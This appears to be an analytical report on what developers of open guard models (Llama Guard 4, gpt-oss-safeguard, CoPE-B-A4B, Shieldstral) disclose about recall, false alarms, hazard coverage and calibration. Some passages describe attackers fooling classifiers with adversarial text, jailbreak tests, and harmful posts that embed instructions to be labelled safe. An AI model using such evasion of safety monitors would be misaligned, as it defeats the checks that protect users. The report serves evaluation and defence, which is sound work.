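Meta recommends Llama Guard 4 for checking users' messages, chatbots' answers or both, but the table covers only answers. The Llama Guard 3 card gave separate results for each. One task can be much harder than the other. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024), Meta's paper on the older image model, reports much lower recall and more false alarms on users' messages with images than on answers, and Meta recommended using that model on answers. A developer who wants to block harmful messages before the chatbot replies has no error rate for Llama Guard 4 for that use. The card reports only that, in some internal tests, checking messages reduced harmful output more than checking answers did, and also raised refusals more.

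The Llama Guard 4 card also omits the threshold and does not mention scores. For Llama Guard 2, Meta used the probability of the model's first output word as a score and flagged anything above 0.5. Developers can extract the same probability from Llama Guard 4, but the card has no results at other thresholds and no evidence on calibration.

### Hazards without separate results

The card gives no separate result for any of the 14 hazards. An average recall of 69% could mean that the model catches 69% of violations in every hazard category, or that it catches 75% in each of 12 categories and none in the thirteenth. The average excludes code interpreter abuse, for which the Llama Guard 3 card reported an F1 of 88.5% and a false positive rate of 12.5%.

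Meta had often published results by hazard before. *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper on the first version, includes them, as does the paper on the image model. The most useful set is in the card for Llama Guard 2, which Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF* reproduces:

| Hazard | Harmful answers missed by Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 4.2% |
| Privacy | 5.7% |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.2% |
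| Intellectual property | 9.9% |
| Hate | 19.0% |
| Specialised advice | 19.2% |
| Sexual content | 22.9% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 26.3% |
| Child exploitation | 26.7% |
| Sex crimes | 27.5% |
| Self-harm | 27.7% |

These rates average 18%. A crisis helpline that saw only the average would expect the model to miss 18 of every 100 harmful answers about self-harm, but the model would miss about 28. Several of the hazards with the highest miss rates are also among the most serious. Llama Guard 4 may have a quite different pattern, but deployers can't tell from its card.

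These figures count a harmful answer as caught even if the model named the wrong hazard. The Llama Guard 4 table likewise measures only whether the model wrote "safe" or "unsafe". A platform that wants to send self-harm cases to one team and fraud to another would rely on the hazard codes, but the card has no evidence of how often they are right.

Meta left defamation and elections out of Llama Guard 2 because a classifier needs current facts to judge them. Llama Guard 4 includes both. Its card warns that these two hazards and intellectual property may require up-to-date knowledge, and it recommends more complex systems for uses where these hazards matter most. A news organisation can learn from the card to be careful about defamation, but not how much of it the model catches.

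MLCommons had the same gap in 2024, when it listed 13 hazards but had tests for only 7. The six without tests were specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content. The 2025 version has 12 hazards, with elections now part of specialised advice, and it tests and grades each one separately. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the grades are separate because different deployments may face different hazards.

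### GuardSet-X: one classifier in different fields

*GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest outside test of Llama Guard 4's coverage, comparing 19 guard models and moderation services. Its data set, also called PolyGuard, has over 100,000 items, about half of them harmful. The team started from more than 150 policy documents, such as platform rules, professional codes and laws, rather than a list of hazards, and used a language model to extract over 1,000 rules. Other language models then wrote examples that broke each rule, along with harmless examples on the same topic.

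The results for Llama Guard 4 range from good to almost useless:

| Field | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 75.9% | 83.5% |
| Law | 65.8% | 56.6% |
| Finance | 60.6% | 58.5% |
| Social media (three types of platform) | 54.8–60.3% | 62.1–65.9% |
| Code generation | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Human resources (two types of company) | 23.7–27.5% | 36.3–39.9% |
| Education | 23.1% | 33.5% |
| EU AI Act | 3.8% | 5.3% |
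| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 3.4% | 6.0% |

If half the legal items were harmful, as in the whole set, the figures for law imply a precision of about 50%, despite the respectable recall. This would mean the model flagged harmless legal text as often as harmful text. A possible reason is that Meta's "specialised advice" hazard covers any specialised legal advice, including good advice.

The very low recall on the two EU laws is a different kind of failure, because Meta never trained Llama Guard 4 to recognise breaches of the AI Act. A fair test of the model's own hazard list would leave those breaches out. Still, the result is a reason for deployers not to assume that "privacy" on the model card means the same thing as data protection law.

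Performance also varied within a single field. Kang and colleagues tested four generations of Llama Guard on 23 risk categories from the rules of Instagram, which Meta owns. Average F1 rose from 29% for the first version to 61% for the fourth, and F1 on misinformation rose from 5% to 69%. But F1 on hate speech fell from 78% for Llama Guard 3 to 73% for Llama Guard 4. A platform that mainly needed to detect hate speech could upgrade because of the better average and get slightly worse results. Across all the models tested, average F1 on the Instagram categories was 72% for hate speech and 27% for people misrepresenting their identity.

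Language models generated the examples, and most of the policies came from Western institutions and global platforms, so the percentages may not hold for real users. The differences between fields are large enough that a deployer in education or human resources should still test the model before relying on it.

### Harms to students

A deployer may also face a harm that is missing from Llama Guard 4's list of hazards. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, drew up a list of risks to children from five expert guides and two databases of AI incidents. For an experiment that covered only education, Kong gave a language model descriptions of 13 real incidents, had it write five harmful requests for each, and then added 65 harmless requests.

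Three older Llama Guard models, two of them versions of Llama Guard 3, caught between 48% and 51% of the 65 harmful requests. Two of the three did not flag a request for a way to cheat in a maths test using AI. Kong concludes that the models need more training on such risks. But 37 of the harmful requests were about cheating, which is not on Meta's list, and others concerned anxiety about schoolwork or a lack of critical thinking. The test therefore shows mainly that the list does not match a school's needs. The test is also small, so a recall of 50% has a 95% interval from about 38% to 62%, and the best and worst models differ by about two requests.

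A school might try to fix this by adding cheating to the list of hazards. Meta's documentation says developers can rewrite the hazard descriptions or write their own, and the model reads them along with each conversation. *TRACE*, however, lists Llama Guard 4 as not supporting custom categories. The card has no test of custom hazards that could resolve this disagreement, so the school would have to write its own test as well as its own definition of cheating.

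### Limitations that Meta states

Meta acknowledges on the card that gaps in the training data may limit the model's common sense, multilingual ability and coverage of the policy. Meta tested the model mostly on conversations with a few images, usually three, and warns that results may differ with many more images.

Meta also warns in the card that attackers may be able to bypass the model, and directs readers to Prompt Guard 2, its separate tool for detecting such attacks, but gives no attack success rate. That rate can vary widely between models. Kang and colleagues took harmful items that five of the strongest guard models had all caught, then added text designed to fool the models. On average, 20% of the altered items got past WildGuard, and 93% got past the larger of two Granite Guardian models from IBM. Llama Guard 4 was not among the five, and Meta's warning would be equally true of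 a model at either end of that range.

Meta states only in its separate documentation, not in the model card, that Llama Guard 4 does not support AI-generated images and is not designed to classify an image without text. A company that wanted to screen an image generator's output could read the whole model card without learning that Llama Guard 4 does not support this use.

### The case for the card

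Llama Guard 4's card is still more useful to a deployer than many others. It reports recall and the false positive rate together, which makes the forecast for 1% harmful traffic possible. Meta also published unflattering results, including a recall of 43% in supported languages. It explained that it had weighted the hazards equally, which keeps a common, easy hazard from dominating the average. Because Meta also released the model, outsiders such as Kang and colleagues could measure some of what the card omits.

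The shared list of hazards also makes classifiers easier to compare. When every developer invents its own categories, a buyer cannot tell whether two classifiers differ in accuracy or in what they count as harmful. Meta omits comparisons with competitors from the card, saying that their models follow different policies. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), which presents another classifier, bases its categories on the MLCommons list to avoid this problem. It leaves out elections because that part of the standard is still unstable.

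However, hazards with the same name can have different definitions. The Llama Guard 4 card does not state which version of the MLCommons list it follows, but its 13 hazards match the 2024 version. Meta's definition treats an answer that contains specialised medical advice as unsafe, whereas the 2025 MLCommons standard accepts the same answer if it includes a disclaimer and a suggestion to see a professional. A health chatbot that always includes both could earn a good grade from MLCommons for specialised advice, while Llama Guard 4 could block many of the same answers.

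## gpt-oss-safeguard and other open guard models: what their cards report

A fixed list of hazards does not suit some deployers, such as the school that wanted to catch cheating. Several newer guard models avoid this problem by applying a policy that the deployer writes. OpenAI released two of them in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone can download and run.

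### Policies written by the user

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) compares the new models with traditional classifiers. Developers train a traditional classifier on thousands of examples labeled according to a policy. The classifier learns the policy only through those labels, so changing the policy requires retraining. gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as input with each item and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A gaming forum could give it a rule about posts that discuss cheating and rewrite the rule the next day without retraining the model.

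Coverage is harder to document for gpt-oss-safeguard because OpenAI cannot list every policy that deployers will write. Meta could report a result for each of Llama Guard 4's 14 hazards. OpenAI can instead state which policies it tested, how it worded them and how often the model applied them correctly.

Open safety models that accept policies supplied by users are becoming the norm. OpenAI launched gpt-oss-safeguard together with the ROOST Model Community, a group of safety practitioners and developers run by Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST). The community has since added CoPE-B-A4B, from the company Zentropi, and Shieldstral, from the French AI company Mistral. In August 2026, Ponak wrote in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that the vast majority of open safety models released that year accept custom policies. NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b*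 describes another model that accepts them.

Members of the community also share "policy packs", which are ready-made policies for particular harms. OpenAI contributed a set on teen safety, and the Christchurch Call Foundation contributed one on terrorist and violent extremist content. ROOST advises deployers to check that a pack is compatible with their setup. A deployer would also have to measure how accurately its own guard model applies the borrowed policy, since error rates depend on both the model and the policy.

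### OpenAI's classification results

The download page for the larger model, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, describes its intended uses but contains no test results. Those are in a separate technical report, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

The report's first test uses OpenAI's own data and measures multi-policy accuracy. The model receives several policies at once and decides for each one whether the item violates it. An item counts as correct only if every decision matches the reference labels, so an item with four of five decisions right counts as wrong. The other two tests use public datasets. OpenAI released one with a 2022 research paper, and the other, ToxicChat, consists of messages that people sent to an open-source chatbot.

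| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal tool) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (general-purpose) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (general-purpose) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

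What an accuracy of 46.3% means depends on the number of policies, which OpenAI does not state. If a model's decisions are independent and each is correct with probability *a*, it gets all *k* of them right with probability *a* to the power *k*. A score of 46.3% would then mean 68% accuracy per decision with two policies, 86% with five and 96% with twenty. A deployer with a single policy cannot tell whether to expect mistakes in about a third of decisions or about one in 25. The measure also treats missed harm and false alarms alike.

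OpenAI calls it especially surprising that such small models outperform gpt-5-thinking on this test. The 20b model leads by only 0.4 percentage points, and the report gives neither the number of test items nor a confidence interval, so readers can't tell whether the lead is due to chance. The gain from specialised training is much clearer, with both models scoring 11 to 14 points above the general-purpose models OpenAI made them from. On the public sets the gain is only 2.5 to 4.2 points, perhaps because a general-purpose model already recognises the common kinds of harm in those sets.

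The F1 scores don't show whether the models err more by missing harmful messages or by raising false alarms. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* reports that about 7% of the messages in ToxicChat's test set are toxic. At that rate, 10,000 messages would include about 700 toxic ones. A classifier with an F1 of 79.3% could miss 35 of them and raise 312 false alarms, or miss 224 and raise 25. OpenAI's report doesn't give the precision or recall figures that would show which of these gpt-oss-safeguard resembles.

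OpenAI's report also omits the wording of the policies, which affects the results. OpenAI used its internal policies for the 2022 set and a short handwritten prompt for ToxicChat but printed neither, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests exactly. Artificial Analysis did print the full policy it wrote for its own test of the same models.

The other missing setting is reasoning effort, which developers can set to low, medium or high. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, a model card that compares many classifiers, reports that the general-purpose gpt-oss-120b caught 87% of self-harm content at the default effort and 79% at low effort. A deployer who chose low effort to save money would not know whether OpenAI's F1 scores for the safeguard models still applied.

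OpenAI states two limitations. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and OpenAI suggests training one for more complex risks. The models can also be too slow and expensive to run on everything a platform publishes, so OpenAI internally uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner should review. A deployer who copies this arrangement also needs to know the small classifier's recall, because the slower model never reviews what the first one misses. If each catches 90% of the harmful content it receives, together they catch 81%.

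### Chatbot tests in a classifier's report

Only two of the report's ten tables report classification results. The others describe how the models behave as chatbots, a use that OpenAI does not recommend. OpenAI explains that it ran these tests because anyone can download the models and use them that way. This is a sensible precaution, and OpenAI labels the tests clearly. However, the results under "Jailbreaks" are for the models as chatbots, so they don't show how easily people can fool the classifier.

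In the disallowed-content tests, the model receives a harmful request and a second model judges whether its answer is safe. The jailbreak test adds text meant to get past a chatbot's refusals. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b gave safe answers in 98.2% to 99.3% of cases, depending on the type of harm, and the 20b model did so in 91.6% to 96.3%.

A chatbot can pass these tests by refusing to answer. A classifier must label the request as a violation, and a refusal would leave the deployer with no label. If an attacker's message tricks the classifier into answering "no violation", the chatbot tests would count that as a success because the answer itself contains nothing unsafe, but the harmful message gets through. A model with a 98% pass rate as a chatbot could therefore have almost any attack success rate as a classifier.

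OpenAI argues that resistance to jailbreaks is less important for these models because their recommended uses are internal. But even an internal tool classifies text from users, some of whom want to get harmful content past it. One of the chatbot tests comes closer to this situation, with a system message that forbids the model to write "access granted" unless a secret condition is met and a user message that tries to make the model write it anyway. The 120b model resisted in 72.8% of cases and the 20b model in 51.2%, both lower rates than those of their general-purpose counterparts. A harmful post could likewise contain an instruction to label it as safe. The models were not classifying anything in this test, so the rates may not apply to classification, but they are a good reason for deployers to run their own tests with such posts.

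The language and bias results have the same limitation. OpenAI gave the models a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages, and the 120b model scored 60.2% in Yoruba at high effort, against an average of 80.9%. OpenAI cautions that the exam does not directly assess classification. The bias test, BBQ, also asks the model to answer questions. Neither test measures how often gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flags harmless posts in Yoruba or in African American English.

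### Recognising harm and following a policy

A guard model can do well on a safety benchmark without following policies well. Ponak explains that the judgments the model learned in training may happen to match the benchmark's rules, in which case it will make mistakes when a deployer's rules differ.

An experiment in Mistral's technical report *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this difference can be. The Shieldstral classifier answers one yes-or-no question about each item, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and its score compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Calvi and colleagues wrote 90 fixed questions covering categories of harm at three levels of detail. For each category, a language model wrote items that fitted the question and harmful items that belonged to a neighbouring category. For example, the question about physical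 violence might be paired with an item about kidnapping, for which the right answer is "no". A classifier that flagged everything harmful would do badly on this test.

The researchers compared versions of the model on these questions and on Aegis 2.0, a public safety data set. They did not report false positive rates, but a reader can work them out. The base model, before safety training, flagged nothing and was right 37.8% of the time, so 37.8% of the items must not have needed flagging.

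| Version of Shieldstral | F1, Aegis 2.0 | Recall, custom questions | Precision, custom questions | False positive rate, custom questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on public data | 88.5% | 46.0% | 90.8% | 8–10% |
| Public data plus generated examples | 87.1% | 95.0% | 75.9% | about 50% |
| Final blend of models | 88.0% | 85.7% | 92.0% | 12–13% |

The three versions perform almost equally on Aegis 2.0. On the custom questions, however, the first missed more than half of the violations, and the second wrongly flagged about half of the items from neighbouring categories, such as pornography and erotic content. A fiction site that banned pornography but allowed erotic content could have lost much of its permitted writing by using the second version. These results come from validation data written by language models, so error rates on real posts may differ.

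On a separate test set of the same kind, the final model had an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Calvi and colleagues deserve credit for publishing a comparison in which another model scored higher than theirs.

Documentation for other guard models also describes limits in how well they follow a policy. The card for *Railz*, a very small guard model, reports a test that keeps the content the same and changes the policy so that the correct verdict reverses. Railz reversed its verdict in 75% of cases. Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, the hosting company's page for a Musubi Labs guard model, warns that the model judges mostly by the content, so editing a single rule may not change the verdict. Even without a number, this warning is useful because it tells deployers that they can't rely on small policy edits. Ponak reports that ROOST found in its own testing that Shieldstral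 works better with detailed policies than with terse ones.

A policy that works well with one version of a model may not work with the next. On sexual content, the precision of Zentropi's classifier fell from 98% in the previous version to 69% in CoPE-B-A4B, while recall rose from 93% to 98%. For every 100 harmful items in the test, false alarms rose from about 2 to 44. Zentropi reports the decline on the card and recommends rewriting the policy to fit the new model. Average F1 across all harm areas still rose, from 80% to 81%.

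Because the wording matters so much, test results for these models reflect both the model and the policy it was given. Artificial Analysis, which compared guard models in partnership with NVIDIA, notes that there is no common standard for evaluating them. It wrote one broad policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and similar instructions for the other models that need them. The instruction for Google's ShieldGemma covered more than the four types of harm Google advertises it for. A low score for ShieldGemma could therefore reflect the instruction as much as the classifier, and readers can judge this because Artificial Analysis published the text.

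### Four guard models compared

The table below compares what developers have published about four open guard models. It covers OpenAI's report of 29 October 2025, Meta's card for Llama Guard 4, Zentropi's card as of 24 June 2026, and Mistral's technical report and its card as of 5 August 2026. The counts include only results from the main tests of each model as a classifier.

| Information | gpt-oss-safeguard | Llama Guard 4 | CoPE-B-A4B | Shieldstral | Count |
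|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | No | Yes | No, precision only | No | 1 of 4 |
| Recall | No | Yes | Yes | In side experiments only | 2 of 4 |
| Results by harm category | No | No | Yes, seven areas | Yes, F1 only | 2 of 4 |
| Attack success rate | As a chatbot only | No | No | No | 0 of 4 |
| Calibration | No | No | No | No | 0 of 4 |
| Error by dialect or group of people | As a chatbot only | No | No | No | 0 of 4 |
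| Error by language | As a chatbot only | English and seven others pooled | No | Yes, F1 only | 2 of 4 |
| Threshold | No | No | No | 0.5 | 1 of 4 |
| Public test data | Partly | No | No | Mostly | 2 of 4 |

None of the four developers reports how often attackers get past the classifier, whether its scores match reality, or whether it treats dialects and groups of people equally, so a deployer would have to measure all three. Four models are too few to represent the whole field.

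Zentropi's results by harm area are the most useful of the four for choosing a model. The card gives precision, recall and F1 for drugs, harassment, hate speech, self-harm, sexual content, toxic speech and violence. It includes weak results, such as a precision of 57% on harassment. It also gives recall for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which OpenAI's report omits. That model's recall averages 82%, but is 94% on toxic speech and 56% on violence. But the comparison may favour CoPE-B-A4B, since Zentropi wrote the policies and took the test items from its own data set.

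The card does not state how many items the test contains, but 39 is the smallest number of harmful items that fits every recall figure in the violence table. If 39 is right, CoPE-B-A4B caught 31 of them, and the 95% interval around its 79% recall runs from about 64% to 89%. A platform that relied on the 79% figure to plan for missed threats could face anywhere from half to almost twice as many misses as it expected.

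Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, reports only F1 for each test. This is defensible because the model and most of the test sets are public, so anyone with a suitable graphics processor can calculate recall and the false positive rate. Nobody outside Zentropi can check that company's figures in the same way. Still, Mistral must have had the underlying counts when it calculated F1, and publishing them would spare every deployer the work.

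Some of the most useful results for Shieldstral are in the technical report and not on the card. The card warns that reliability varies between languages. In the report, Calvi and colleagues give F1 scores on users' messages of 91.4% in English, 77.9% in Arabic and 55.5% in Indonesian. The card lists Arabic as a supported language but not Indonesian. A developer working in Arabic who read only the card would expect some loss of quality but could not tell how much.

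Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) calls the model's score "calibrated", but neither the card nor the technical report compares the scores with actual rates of harm. Without that comparison, a deployer cannot safely calculate a threshold from how harmful misses are relative to false alarms.

Musubi Labs provides better guidance on thresholds. For PolicyLM's built-in list of harms, the balanced threshold is 0.46 and the one for fewer false alarms is 0.59. For custom policies, they are 0.115 and 0.435. A developer might assume that 0.5 is a neutral choice, but it is more than four times the balanced threshold for custom policies. Baseten warns against using it because PolicyLM then misses too many violations of those policies. Zentropi gives no threshold, but it warns that thresholds chosen for its previous model will not carry over, because the new one tends to be more confident. It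 recommends recalibrating on a labelled sample of the deployer's own traffic.

Small developers sometimes disclose serious faults in more detail than large ones. The card for *opus moderation 2*, a classifier that also detects jailbreak attempts, reports that it wrongly flags 42.8% of harmless long prompts as attacks even at a threshold of 0.7. The developer's earlier test had measured only recall, which looked good, and the fault appeared after the developer added harmless prompts that resembled the attacks.

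The same card explains how the risk of a false positive grows when a deployer splits a long document into sections and blocks it if any section triggers the classifier. With *N* independent sections and a false positive rate of *p* for each, the chance of blocking a harmless document is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Even a 5% rate would block about 99% of harmless documents with 85 sections. A company planning to screen contracts or research papers this way could learn from the card that it would fail.

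In its card for *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, a version that accepts images, Zentropi states that the published numbers measure only text classification and that no public benchmark yet covers the model's work on images. ROOST reports that the gaming company Roblox released a public test set with its classifier for personal information. Others can use the set to compare that classifier with their own.

### Wider surveys of model documentation

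Two surveys of AI models in general found a similar pattern. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) collected 43 ethical requirements for documentation from guidelines and existing frameworks, and checked ten model cards for them. All ten described the quality of the training or test data, process or results. The cards contained almost no information on fairness, and none explained the trade-offs its developer had made between competing goals. The five cards that earlier studies had praised covered 13 of the 43 requirements between them, and the five for models then popular on Hugging Face covered 11.

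Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may treat model cards as marketing, describing strengths in detail and risks in brief disclaimers. None of the ten cards they examined was for a safety classifier. The comparison needs some care because a classifier's test results on harmful content describe its main ability, which gives developers a commercial reason to publish them. Figures for attack success and errors by dialect are closer to the risks that ordinary model cards neglect, and the documentation for all four guard models in the table lacks them.

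The larger survey, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, December 2025), examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found 947 different section names, 97 of them for usage information. More than 90% of the cards covered architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially. Engineers who only need to run a model are therefore fairly well served. For example, an engineer setting up CoPE-B-A4B took the required software version from its card, as recorded on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's site for tracking technical work.

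Mamirov and colleagues also scored the documentation of 50 models on a weighted scale. Three language models voted on whether the documentation covered each topic in detail, superficially or not at all. The largest losses were 148 points for deceptive behaviour, 124 for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 for child safety. Each of these topics is worth 4 points per model, or 200 in total, so the models lost between 58% and 74% of the available points. The ranking depends partly on the weights. Results of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, are worth only 1 point per model, so the most they could lose is 50 points.

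The scale doesn't score false positive rate, calibration or threshold separately. Of its 25 points for safety evaluation, up to 15 are for jailbreak resistance, disallowed content, hallucinations and fairness. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard gives detailed results on all four topics and could earn most of those 15 points, but all of these results come from testing the model as a chatbot.

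## Tests of whether guard models' scores can be trusted

None of the four developers compared above reports calibration, but outsiders can measure it for any guard model they can run themselves. They have done so since 2024, and most of the models they tested gave scores that differed considerably from their actual chance of being right.

### Reading a probability from a verdict

A guard model such as Llama Guard writes its verdict as a word, "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model writes a word, it computes a number called a logit for every word or word fragment it knows, and a higher logit makes that word more likely. To get a probability, Liu and colleagues take the logits of the two verdict words, written *z* below, and ignore all the others:

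P(unsafe) = e^(*z*_unsafe) / (e^(*z*_unsafe) + e^(*z*_safe))

The probability of "unsafe" depends only on the difference between the two logits. It is 50% if they are equal and 95% if the "unsafe" logit is 3 higher. The method requires access to the logits, so it works for open models but not for services that hide them.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. Confidence here means the probability of the verdict the model gave, so a message with a 3% probability of being unsafe gets a "safe" verdict with 97% confidence. The tester sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

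ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 messages and three bins:

| Confidence | Messages | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Weighted gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 88% | 10 | 7.0 |

The ECE is 0.5 + 2.0 + 7.0, or 9.5%. The model is overconfident in every bin. A platform that accepted all the verdicts in the top bin without review would expect 14 mistakes among the 700 messages and get 84.

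A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be bad at finding harm. In traffic that is 1% harmful, a program that always answers "safe" with 99% confidence has an ECE of zero but misses all the harmful content.

### The first broad test

In a 2024 paper, revised in 2025, Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on twelve public data sets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on users' messages was 14.4%, for the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. On chatbots' answers, the lowest was 11.4%, for MD-Judge. They consider anything above 10% poor.

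The most common fault was overconfidence. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence, but were wrong more often than that confidence implies. MD-Judge and two models from NVIDIA's Aegis family were less overconfident.

Calibration error also varied widely between data sets. WildGuard's ECE averaged 14.4%, but it was 4.4% on one set of users' messages and 33.8% on another. A deployer could not have predicted from the average how far to trust the scores on its own traffic.

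Overconfidence accounts for less than half of WildGuard's ECE of 34.9% on harmful requests that testers had disguised with jailbreaks. WildGuard's F1 on these requests was 92.8%, which means that at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. At least 21 of the 35 percentage points must therefore come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence. A deployer who raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 to reduce false alarms could miss many of the attacks that WildGuard catches at 0.5.

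Calibration also varied with the chatbot whose answers the guard model was checking. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on answers from Qwen and 37.3% on answers from Koala, an older chatbot. Each figure is based on only about 60 answers, and ECE tends to be too high on small samples, so the exact values are unreliable. Still, deployers have reason to measure calibration again if the developer's tests did not include their chatbot.

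### Two methods of recalibration

Temperature scaling divides both logits by a number *T*, the temperature, before converting them into a probability. If the logit for "unsafe" is higher by 3 and *T* is 3, the difference shrinks to 1 and the probability of "unsafe" falls from 95% to 73%. The same word still has the higher logit, so verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 do not change. The user chooses the *T* that best fits a set of labelled examples.

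How well this works depends on those examples. Liu and colleagues first fitted *T* on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless ones with alarming words, and used it on the other data. Average ECE on chatbots' answers fell for eight of the nine models, by less than four percentage points each, but MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

They then fitted *T* on 100 examples from the same source as one of the test sets. Llama Guard 3's ECE on answers in that set had risen from 11.1% to 13.0% with the XSTest temperature, but it fell to 8.6% with the matching one. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) fitted *T* on half of a pool of test items and measured ECE on the other half, where it fell much more, by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu's six models were general-purpose language models, so guard models may not improve as much. Both results suggest that a deployer should fit the temperature on a labelled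 sample of its own traffic instead of reusing one fitted on other data.

Contextual calibration adjusts a guard model's probabilities without labelled examples. The user gives the model a blank message, such as a single space, and treats any leaning towards "safe" or "unsafe" as bias. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank message a 90.5% chance of being safe. To adjust for this bias, the user divides each label's probability for a real message by its probability for the blank one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

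Suppose a model rates a blank message 90% safe and a real message 80% safe. Contextual calibration divides the real message's scores by the blank message's scores, which gives 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89 for "safe" and 0.20 / 0.10 = 2 for "unsafe". These rescale to 31% and 69%, so the verdict changes from "safe" to "unsafe". Such changes can alter recall and the false positive rate, so a deployer who uses contextual calibration needs to measure both again.

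On users' messages, contextual calibration lowered the average ECE for five of the six models that can check them, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard rates a blank message 99.5% safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200. This helped on the disguised attacks, where WildGuard's confidence had been too low, and its ECE fell from 34.9% to 26.2%. Temperature scaling hardly changed its ECE on those attacks. On chatbots' answers, contextual calibration raised the average ECE for seven of the nine models.

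Liu and colleagues conclude that neither method fully solves the problem and ask developers to report calibration when releasing new guard models. Their request predates the release of all four models compared in the previous section.

### Newer guard models

In the newest large comparison, *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 guard models, including Llama Guard 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, on seven data sets. The paper also presents their own guard model, LLaDA-Guard. The table lists their results beside those of Liu and colleagues and of Hu, who had no guard model to promote.

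| Guard model | Liu and colleagues, users' messages | Liu and colleagues, chatbots' answers | Hu | Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 24.0% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.8% | 9.2% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | not tested | not tested | 17.8% | 11.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 12.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | not tested | not tested | not tested | 13.8% |
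| LLaDA-Guard | not tested | not tested | not tested | 8.75% |

LLaDA-Guard came first. The paper's abstract compares it with Qwen3Guard, which scored five percentage points lower, but Llama Guard 3 scored less than one point lower.

The studies also disagree about the older models. Lek and colleagues found Llama Guard 3 better calibrated than WildGuard, but Hu found it worse. They used different data sets, and one of Hu's overlaps with WildGuard's training data, which may have helped WildGuard. An ECE in a model card would therefore be hard to interpret unless the card named the test data.

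Llama Guard 4 was less well calibrated than Llama Guard 3, which it replaced, and the decline is much larger when measured by negative log-likelihood. This is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. A wrong verdict scores 4.6 at 99% confidence and 0.9 at 60%. Llama Guard 3 averaged 0.47, while Llama Guard 4 averaged 1.69, which is worse than the 0.69 a program would get by always answering 50%. Llama Guard 4's ECE is ordinary, so the likely cause is a small number of mistakes made with almost complete certainty. A deployer who skips human review of the most confident verdicts would miss those mistakes.

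For commercial services, deployers often have only the provider's claims to rely on. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, Kivlichan announced for OpenAI that its moderation service's scores now represent probabilities more accurately. The results by category in OpenAI's document for developers are not evidence for this, because they use AUPRC, which measures how well a classifier ranks items and would stay the same if OpenAI halved every score.

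### Thresholds after a model update

OpenAI has also presented calibration as a way to make upgrades easier. In its developer forum post *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI said that thresholds developers set with one model "should work very similarly" on later ones. The recalibration warning in its current guide is more cautious.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measures how badly an old threshold can fail for guardrail probes. These are small classifiers that read the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. A probe takes little compute because it does not need a separate guard model, but it depends on the internal workings of the chatbot it protects, which change whenever the developer updates the chatbot.

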